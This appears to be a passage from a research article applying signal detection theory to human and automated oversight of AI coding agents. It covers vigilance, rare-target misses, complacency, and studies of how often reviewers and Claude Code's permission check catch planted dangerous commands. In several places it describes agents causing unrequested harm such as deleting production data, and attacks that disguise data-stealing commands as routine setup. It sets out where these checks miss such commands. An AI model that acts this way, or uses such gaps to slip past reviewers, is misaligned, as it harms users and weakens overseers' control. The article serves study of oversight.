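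The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. A cautious first stage therefore makes sense in this design. The second stage cleared 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Using the first stage alone would catch about one more of them than the full check, but would also block about 810 more acceptable actions. That would be worthwhile only if a miss did roughly 780 times as much harm as a false alarm.

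Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 actions on average if 8.5% of them set off false alarms, and after about 5,000 if 0.4% did.

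These values of d′ are less certain than they look, partly because the two rates come from different datasets. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions in the company's own use of Claude Code. The miss rates come from just 52 real dangerous actions, which employees had refused at the time or flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from this set, so the true miss rate may be higher.

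The full check missed 9 of the 52 actions, a miss rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Its d′ could therefore be between about 3.2 and 4.0, before allowing for any bias in how the 52 were chosen. Even a miss rate of 30% would be lower than the 41% expected from a change of criterion alone, so the gain in sensitivity is probably real. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the first stage's miss rate comes from the same 52 actions.

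### Applying the theory to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, and propose using signal detection theory to study what affects detection. They look for features of the task, the system and the person that could change people's sensitivity to errors or their readiness to report them.

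They also apply the theory to unfair decisions, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a hiring system shortlists men more often than women, that is an error when the standard is equal shortlisting rates, but it may not be when the standard is equal accuracy for each group. The same objection could count as a hit or a false alarm, so the overseer's d′ would depend on the standard. Agent evaluations have a similar problem when reviewers disagree about which actions are risky, as Turan's did.

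*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also uses the theory as part of a broader framework. It describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which people gather cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. This works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly.

Missing or unnoticed information mainly lowers d′. A person who approves a command that runs a script can't judge the script if the prompt doesn't show it, however attentive they are. Interpretation can affect both numbers, because it includes judging what a cue means and, as Gaube and colleagues note, weighing the perceived downsides of errors and interventions. A reviewer whose manager complains about every delay may see the same danger that a colleague sees and still let the action through.

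Giving an overseer more information doesn't always raise d′. Claude Code's permission check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included these, the check did worse on the set of real dangerous actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

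Neither d′ nor the criterion measures whether an overseer can stop an error after noticing it. Gaube and colleagues treat intervention as a separate process, which requires authority, skill and an available action that would help.

### Where the simple model breaks down

Some kinds of error are much harder to recognise than others, but a single d′ treats them all as lying on one bell curve. Anthropic also tested its check on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a system. The full check missed 5.7% of these, compared with 17% of the real dangerous actions. With the same false-alarm rate, d′ is 4.2 for the artificial attempts and 3.6 for the real actions.

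Many of the real misses don't fit a single scale of danger. The overseer has to judge both how dangerous an action is and whether the user agreed to it, and may be good at one and poor at the other. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the dangerous operation, such as overwriting the history of a shared project, but wrongly treated a vague request like "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for it.

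Predictions from d′ can be badly wrong when easy and hard errors are mixed. Suppose half of an agent's errors are obvious, with a d′ of 4, and half are subtle, with a d′ of 1. An overseer with a false-alarm rate of 2% would catch 97% of the obvious errors and 15% of the subtle ones, or 56% overall. A 56% detection rate with a 2% false-alarm rate implies a d′ of 2.2. If the overseer became more willing to object and the false-alarm rate rose to 10%, a d′ of 2.2 would predict a detection rate of 82%. The actual rate would be 69%, because the overseer was already catching nearly all the obvious errors and would still miss most of the subtle ones.

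The basic model also treats each action as a separate decision, but some problems become clear only over many steps. An agent that slowly copies a customer database may never take an action that looks alarming on its own. Gaube and colleagues point out that some signals appear only in aggregate or are spread across different parts of a system.

If the evidence from each step is independent and the overseer adds it up correctly, d′ grows with the square root of the number of steps. A d′ of 0.5 from one step becomes 2 after 16 steps. With a neutral criterion, the detection rate rises from 60% to 84%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 40% to 16%. But much of the database may have left the company by then, so a detection rate for this kind of error needs to count only the errors caught by a deadline, such as before any data leaves.

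An overseer who judges each action separately gets none of this benefit, and the false alarms add up. If the overseer wrongly objects to 2% of acceptable actions, and each decision is independent, a run of 50 acceptable actions has a 64% chance of drawing at least one needless objection.

Finally, the overseer may have to gather the evidence. A reviewer can run a test, open a file or ask the agent's user what they meant, as Sinan Can Demir did when he asked a chatbot to check his reading of the suspicious code. In such cases the reviewer has to decide whether to investigate before deciding whether to object, and d′ depends partly on how much effort the reviewer thinks the investigation is worth.

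Suppose a missed error takes 100 minutes to repair and a two-minute test would settle whether an action is safe. If 5% of actions are errors, approving an action unchecked adds an average of five minutes of repair work, so the test is worth running. If only 0.1% are errors, the average is six seconds, and a reviewer who wanted to save time would skip the test. In the basic model, rare errors change only the best criterion, but here they also lower d′ because the reviewer stops collecting the evidence that would separate errors from acceptable actions.

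More investigation doesn't guarantee better judgement, though. In Benk and Miller's experiment, one group explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. Their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone, but their d′ was not significantly higher than the other groups'.

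## Why detection falls with time, rarity and trust

An overseer's detection rate can fall even if the agent makes the same kinds of error all day. Psychologists have studied three reasons for this, mostly in separate experiments. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Automation complacency is a failure to check a machine properly once it seems reliable.

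Time, rarity and trust all affect someone who supervises a reliable agent for a whole afternoon, so it's easy to blame tiredness for misses that have another cause. Each cause needs a different remedy. A break may help an overseer whose attention is fading, but errors will be just as rare afterwards.

### Mackworth's clock test

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance in 1948. His participants, who came from the UK military, watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. According to Noyes's short history of this research, participants typically detected fewer double steps as time went on and took longer to report the ones they did detect.

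*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, reproduces curves from three early laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours, so the share of targets missed rose from about 30% to nearly 50%.

Mackworth found several ways to reduce the decline, including shorter watches, a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, feedback on performance and, in the short term, amphetamines. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, which should worry any organisation that relies on telling its reviewers to be careful.

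### Does judgement get worse, or does the criterion rise?

In 1963, two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to the decline in detection over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter while their sensitivity, d′, stayed the same. But Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that d′ fell when people watched a clock hand for occasional pauses. By 1977, John Swets had reviewed several dozen such experiments and judged that a stricter criterion often explained the whole decline. When d′ fell, it fell by about 20%.

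Raja Parasuraman's experiments, published in 1979, explained part of the disagreement. In one task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in one of them, so each burst contained everything they needed to judge it. In another, they heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual one. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, for three blocks of 15 minutes.

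Hits and false alarms both fell over time in all four combinations of task and speed, as happens when the criterion rises. But d′ fell in only one combination, where people had to rely on memory and the sounds came quickly. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, d′ also fell only when people had to remember the normal brightness.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and d′ or a similar measure fell in the vast majority of them. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55, in units based on the random variation within each study. The size of the fall depended on the combination of task features. When people compared a physical quality such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest event rates and about 1.0 at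 the fastest.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity could be an artefact of how sensitivity is calculated. People in modern vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. If their criterion rises, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the calculation counts the missing hits as lost sensitivity.

Suppose, for example, that an overseer's true d′ stays at 4 while a rising criterion lowers the detection rate from 93% to 84%. The true false-alarm rate drops from 0.6% to 0.1%, but in a test with 100 acceptable actions, the overseer may well raise no false alarms before or after the change. With the usual correction for zero counts, the measured d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.6, although the overseer can still tell errors from acceptable actions as well as before.

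To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, such as names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still rose over time, but sensitivity no longer fell.

In *A critical examination*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. *The vigilance decrement* supports them on one point, that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the earlier literature. The animal experiment shows that a change of criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity, but it can't show that this happened in all 138 conditions of the meta-analysis.

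### Lapses of attention

A third possibility is that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated this from the other two by varying signal strength. An overseer who has raised their criterion still notices very strong signals, but one whose attention has lapsed misses strong and weak signals alike, so detection no longer gets close to 100% even for the strongest signals.

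A comparison of the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults showed that the criterion had become stricter, sensitivity had fallen and lapses had become more common. Later work has supported the loss of sensitivity less well than the other two changes. An online replication by Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity.

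*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero et al., 2022) reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis had found a drop in sensitivity, but lapses accounted for that drop in the reanalysis. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato et al., 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decline in detection to lapses and a stricter criterion.

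These causes are hard to distinguish in an ordinary test of an overseer. The attentive overseer in the earlier example catches 80% of errors and objects to 2% of acceptable actions. The table shows how each cause, acting alone, would affect false alarms if this overseer's detection fell to 60% by the end of the day.

| Cause of the fall to 60% detection | False-alarm rate | Needless objections in 950 acceptable actions |
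|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 0.4% | 4 |
| Lower sensitivity, same evidence needed to object | 2% | 19 |
| Approving everything during lapses, a quarter of the time | 1.5% | 14 |

The difference between 14 and 19 needless objections could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the overseer's judgement is as good as ever whenever they are paying attention. An evaluator who ignored lapses would also misread this row, calculating that d′ had fallen from 2.9 to 2.4 and that the criterion had risen.

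Lapses also affect which errors escape. An overseer with a raised criterion mostly lets through doubtful cases, while one who has stopped reading can approve even a command that deletes a production database. A ten-minute lapse lets through every error in those ten minutes, and this clustering makes the independence formula inaccurate.

### Why attention fades

The traditional explanation for the vigilance decrement was underload, meaning that the task is so dull that people become drowsy or let their minds wander. Under the rival explanation, resource depletion, sustained monitoring uses up a limited capacity for processing information faster than it can recover. As evidence against underload, Grier and colleagues (2003) point out that people rate vigilance tasks as mentally demanding on the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire.

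Forcing oneself to attend to something boring can also feel like hard work, so high workload scores don't settle the question. Thomson, Besner and Smilek have proposed a compromise in which attentional capacity stays the same, but people gradually lose control over it and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Both theories predict that monitoring gets worse with time, so a falling detection rate doesn't show which is right.

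Observers may raise their criterion for reporting a signal even without fatigue. In the late 1970s, A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to start by reporting more signals than there were, then adjusted their reports towards the true number. On this account, much of the decline in detection comes from learning that signals are rare. An overseer who starts work with a new agent might likewise object often in the first hour, then less once it becomes clear that most actions are fine.

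*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain everything and that several causes often operate together. This is probably right, but it gives employers no simple rule for how long a shift should be. Shorter shifts should help if fatigue causes the misses, but if reviewers miss errors because they have correctly learned that errors are rare, a fresh reviewer with the same knowledge will miss them too.

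### A trial with more than a million women

Breast screening in England provided an unusually large test of whether fatigue matters in practice. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen, and traditionally both read a batch in the same order. If their attention fades, both will be least attentive to the same women, those at the end of the batch.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*, randomly assigned batches of mammograms so that the second expert read them either in the same order as the first or in reverse. In a reversed batch, the mammograms one expert read last were among the first the other read. The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres.

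Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when the order was reversed and in 0.87% when it was the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so any benefit was probably smaller than 4 extra cancers per 10,000 women, or about 5% of the cancers found.

The remedy tested in the trial could have failed even if the readers did get worse. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), a later study by the same group, examined how accuracy changed within batches and found no vigilance decrement. Readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, with no significant change in the share of cancers they detected. In signal detection terms, their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue improved.

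The result is strong evidence against assuming that experts get steadily worse at real work. It doesn't rule out a decline over longer periods, because a batch of 35 cases takes much less than a working day. Mammograms also stay on the screen until the reader is done with them, unlike the double step of a clock hand.

### Rare targets

Mammogram readers can miss many cancers simply because cancer is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this prevalence effect in the laboratory in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. People searched cluttered pictures, loosely modelled on X-rays of luggage, for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

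People still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare. For 1,000 pictures, these rates imply 35 missed tools at 50% prevalence and 3 at 1%. The number of targets fell by a factor of 50, but the number missed fell by a factor of only about 12.

People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they rush. At low prevalence, they got used to answering "no" and gave up on empty pictures very quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. These people had apparently noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key.

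That explains only part of the effect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) ran a series of experiments with more realistic images of luggage, and the effect survived several attempts to remove it. When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues attributed this to a change of criterion, with little or no change in sensitivity.

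Baddeley and Colquhoun found the same pattern in a 1969 vigilance experiment. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms became more common as it increased. Over the session, d′ did not change, but the criterion rose slightly, and it rose more when larger discs were rare.

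A higher criterion for rare targets makes sense only if misses aren't too harmful. In airport screening, the rarity of bombs doesn't justify missing one.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Readers missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

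The hospital's readers missed two and a half times as many cancers in their daily work as the radiologists did in the test, even though the images were the same. Testers who plant errors too densely could therefore overestimate detection even if every planted error were realistic.

The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied how often abnormalities appeared in chest X-rays, from 28% of cases down to 2%, and found no significant effect on accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve. That area reflects how well readers can tell abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how much evidence they need before reporting an abnormality. Readers who began to need more evidence would miss more cases, but the area could stay the same.

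### Planting threats in airport luggage

Because real threats are rare, airports add fake ones. Threat image projection software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are real until they respond, and then the system tells them whether they caught or missed a planted one.

The planted threats let the airport estimate each screener's detection rate during ordinary work. They also make threats less rare, which should lower the criterion. Wolfe and colleagues found support for a similar approach in 2007 experiments, where short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

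The two jobs conflict, though, because planting very few threats keeps the work realistic but provides little data on any one screener. If one bag in 100 has a planted threat, a screener who inspects 1,000 bags will see about ten. If the screener catches eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is roughly 49% to 94%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 71% and 87%, but the screener has to inspect about 10,000 bags to see that many threats.

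Planting more threats would give an answer sooner, but it would also change the behaviour the airport wants to measure. The detection rate measured while the programme is running applies to screeners who regularly see threats and receive feedback. If the airport then switched the programme off, it could expect them to perform worse.

If testers spend a month planting dangerous commands among those an AI agent sends a reviewer for approval, the result applies only to reviewers who keep receiving planted commands. If the planted commands don't resemble the agent's real errors, a reviewer could also learn to recognise the testers' style and catch every planted command while missing the agent's own errors.

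### Trust in a machine that works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people monitor a system that already checks itself. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Their main task was to steer by hand and manage the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for faults. They had to step in when the routine missed one.

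For some people, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the faults it missed. Its steady performance seems to have led them to stop checking, even when that performance was poor.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Time alone does not easily explain this, since a vigilance decrement should also appear in people who only monitor. A better explanation is that people with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever seems not to need it. This is often a sensible use of limited attention until the machine fails.

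A supervisor may also check too much, neglecting the steering to check everything equally no matter how well the machine performs. The experiment compared detection rates but didn't set an ideal amount of checking, so we can't tell from it how much of the reduced attention was a mistake.

More recent studies have looked at people who can accept or reject a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical reasoning, observes that the case for such systems assumes a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician who uses it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

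Experience therefore helped a good deal but didn't remove the influence of wrong advice. This comparison of right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Their accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 6 of them (12.5%) said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

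These figures measure both how often the physicians rejected wrong answers and whether they recognized that the system was broken. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so a physician who always followed it would have scored zero. Their 58% accuracy means they often rejected individual answers, though some may have been guessing. Most still didn't conclude that the system itself was broken. An overseer can catch many of an agent's errors without ever stopping the agent.

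The trial also tested a common remedy, having physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve performance. In the final block, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The result is surprising and one small trial can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to treat the remedy as a proven safeguard.

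In the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so the drop in accuracy could reflect confusing evidence as well as misplaced trust. Neely notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that the AI's failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. A slower decline would presumably be harder to notice, but it would also leave more of the AI's answers correct.

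People don't always trust machines too much. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and mostly preferred their own judgement. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts that study with its own pilot, in which the participants, mainly nurses, accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less on average.

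The dermatologists were specialists who could judge the images themselves, while the nurses evaluated short written cases. The difference in results suggests that people rely more on a machine when its answers are hard to check. It also shows why asking reviewers how much they trust an agent is a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

### From clock hands to commands

Most vigilance experiments use simple, brief signals, such as a brighter flash or a longer line. A person supervising an AI agent has to understand a command, a code change or a plan. Whether the experimental results apply to this kind of supervision depends partly on how the person works.

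An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when signals stay in view, and the mammogram results fit this. A person watching an agent's log scroll past is much more like Mackworth's participants, so fading attention is probably a bigger risk for monitoring than for approval.

Speed and memory may also affect detection. According to Swets, Parasuraman's analysis linked the loss of sensitivity with tasks in which events arrive at least once every 2.5 seconds and have to be compared with a remembered standard. Few overseers can read commands that fast, but many have to remember what the user asked for an hour ago. Displaying the original request beside each command might help by removing the need to remember it, but experiments with tones are not enough to show that it would.

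Studies of tasks that require thought have given mixed results. In 1984, Joel Warm and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when people looked for pairs whose digits differed by no more than one. It rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the improvement, and later experiments have found results ranging from no change to an ordinary decline.

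Some of these tasks may not have tested thinking. If people can easily see both digits, they don't need to weigh uncertain evidence to tell whether one is odd and the other even. Their errors probably come from slips or guesses, so a calculated fall in d′ would be misleading. Other studies blurred the letters or digits or crowded them together, so people may have had trouble seeing them.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, designed a task to avoid both problems. Every 1.5 seconds, people saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the average was typical of normal or abnormal conditions. One set in five was abnormal. From the first four minutes to the last four, people lapsed more often and became less likely to guess "abnormal" during a lapse, but their estimates of the average became more precise.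 These changes partly cancelled out, and detection changed little.

This task is closer to checking an agent's work than watching a clock is, but errors were far more common than they would be in a good agent's work, and each judgement took a second or two. Reviewing a long code change involves many judgements, and a reviewer can stop before reaching the line that matters. Wolfe and colleagues found that people gave up early when targets were rare. That habit could be more harmful in code review than in a search of a single picture.

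The prevalence effect seems likely to carry over, because it concerns how much evidence people demand and how long they look, neither of which depends on the target being visual. Complacency seems likely to carry over too, since the conditions that produced it in the flight simulator are common among people who use agents. They have other work to do, the agent behaves steadily, and checking it takes time away from that work. The evidence doesn't support a particular figure for fatigue over hours of reading code, so an evaluator would have to measure it by giving reviewers comparable errors early and late in the same day.

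## What people catch when they supervise AI agents

Several research groups have shown planted errors to people supervising AI agents or checking similar work, and counted how many they caught. The largest of these experiments is Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers answering permission prompts in Claude Code. Smaller ones have covered finished code, answers a web agent found, and tasks on manipulative websites. Detection ranged from about 5% to 75%, depending on the error and what the person could see.

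### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

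The sample is large, so chance adds little uncertainty. The testers' refusal rate was 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%), and the block rate of auto mode's check was 89% (87% to 91%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the testers would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

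Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, we don't know how the misses were spread among people. Every tester may have had a 13.6% chance of noticing any such command, or 13.6% of them may have read every prompt while the rest read none. Over five dangerous commands, 52% of testers would refuse at least one in the first case, compared with 13.6% in the second. Anthropic would have to test each person several times to find out which explanation is closer.

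### Poor judgement or a high criterion?

To tell whether the testers had low sensitivity or a high criterion, we would need their false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report. The nearest substitute comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, where users reject 3% of permission prompts. Treating all of those rejections as false alarms gives

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.8

and a criterion, c, of about 1.5.

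This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines the testers' detection rate with other people's rejections, some of which were surely justified. A true false-alarm rate of 1% would raise d′ to 1.2, and one of 5% would lower it to 0.5. Sensitivity looks low and the criterion high in either case.

With a d′ of 0.8 and a neutral criterion, the testers would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refused about 35% of the safe ones. Someone who sees 50 safe prompts in an afternoon would refuse 17 or 18 of them. Most users would switch the prompts off long before that. Asking people to object more readily is therefore a poor remedy unless the prompts also become easier to judge.

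An experiment that did measure false alarms found similarly low sensitivity. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that specifies what must be true of the function's result. A language model had written the assertions, and half were wrong. The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.6.

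That is slightly below the estimate for Anthropic's testers, yet the programmers caught more than three times as large a share of the errors. Their criterion was only 0.3. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison of d′, but the gap in the criterion is what we would expect from the prevalence effect, since half the assertions were wrong, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The programmers also only had to judge, while the testers were trying to complete a coding task.

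The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, so it didn't indicate how accurate they were. Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve their judgement overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99).

The missing false-alarm rate also makes it impossible to explain why detection fell from 17% to 5% within sessions. If testers wrongly refused 3% of safe prompts early on, their d′ was about 0.9, and any of three changes could have cut detection to 5%. A loss of sensitivity could do so with false alarms still at 3%. A stricter criterion, with sensitivity unchanged, would lower false alarms to about 0.5%. Approving 70% of prompts without reading them would lower false alarms to about 0.9%.

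These possibilities would be fairly easy to tell apart with the right records. Suppose 200 testers each answered 50 safe prompts late in a session. Among those 10,000 answers, we would expect about 300 needless refusals if sensitivity had fallen, 50 if the criterion had risen and 90 if people had stopped reading.

The decline may not have happened within individual people. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different testers. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so they could be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the command's position or how many testers were in each group.

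### From paid testers to ordinary users

The testers didn't own the code and lost nothing if the agent deleted it, so they were probably less careful than someone working on their own project. Other features of the study could have inflated the detection rate. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A planted command may also look out of place, whereas an agent's own mistake is usually connected to the task. We can't say which of these effects is larger, and the narrow confidence interval doesn't account for any of them.

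Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article that announced auto mode as the new default. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI coding tools, agreed on his blog that the check is better than asking people to approve each action. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

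In records of ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, which fits the idea that people approve out of habit. But most prompts are presumably for safe commands, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work.

But people reject plans for many reasons besides error. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people often step in because they left a preference out of their instructions. A shopper, for example, may only think to specify a brand of toothpaste after seeing what the agent is about to buy. The 39% therefore measures how often users wanted a different plan, which may be quite different from how often they caught a bad one.

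Anthropic also compared the harm in manual and automated sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

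Anthropic did not randomly assign sessions to the two modes, and people who choose auto mode may have more experience, set different tasks or work on less sensitive systems. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so we can't tell which mode leads to more harm per session without knowing how often each mode's sessions were flagged. As a hypothetical example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, 6.3 in every 10,000 manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 7.2 in every 10,000 automated ones.

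Manual approval also doesn't mean that a person reviews every action. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again". New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and people give it more freedom as they gain experience.

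All this lowers the detection rate of manual approval in practice. If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. Rules that approve commands in advance would reduce that share further.

### Commands that hide their effects

Many harmful commands look routine, unlike the ones in Anthropic's study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files, and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, as when an agent asks to run a script called setup.py.

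Willison describes an attack that exploits this gap. A software package could tell the agent to download model files before running its tests, using a download program that steals data. Someone who reads the command sees a normal project setup step.

Automated checks face the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested them on pairs of tasks in which a command is harmful in one task and the corresponding command is safe in the other. Claude Code's built-in check blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That share fell to 6.9% with a replacement check that also receives a report of the command's observed effects.

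That check blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe counterparts, for a d′ of about 3.3. Without the report of the command's effects, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe counterparts.

The 89% in Anthropic's study therefore depends on which commands the company chose. The check missed 12% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. People who read only a command's text would presumably struggle with the same disguised cases that the check misses, so their 13.6% could be even lower on commands like these.

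### Defects that pass the tests

A person who reviews finished code has more time and more evidence than one who answers a prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't detect, and in two it had an obvious defect that made the tests fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the supplied tests covered only basic functions.

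Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate was 75% for a billing function that ignored refunds, but only 8% for a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The obvious defects have no comparable detection rate, because participants couldn't move on until the tests passed.

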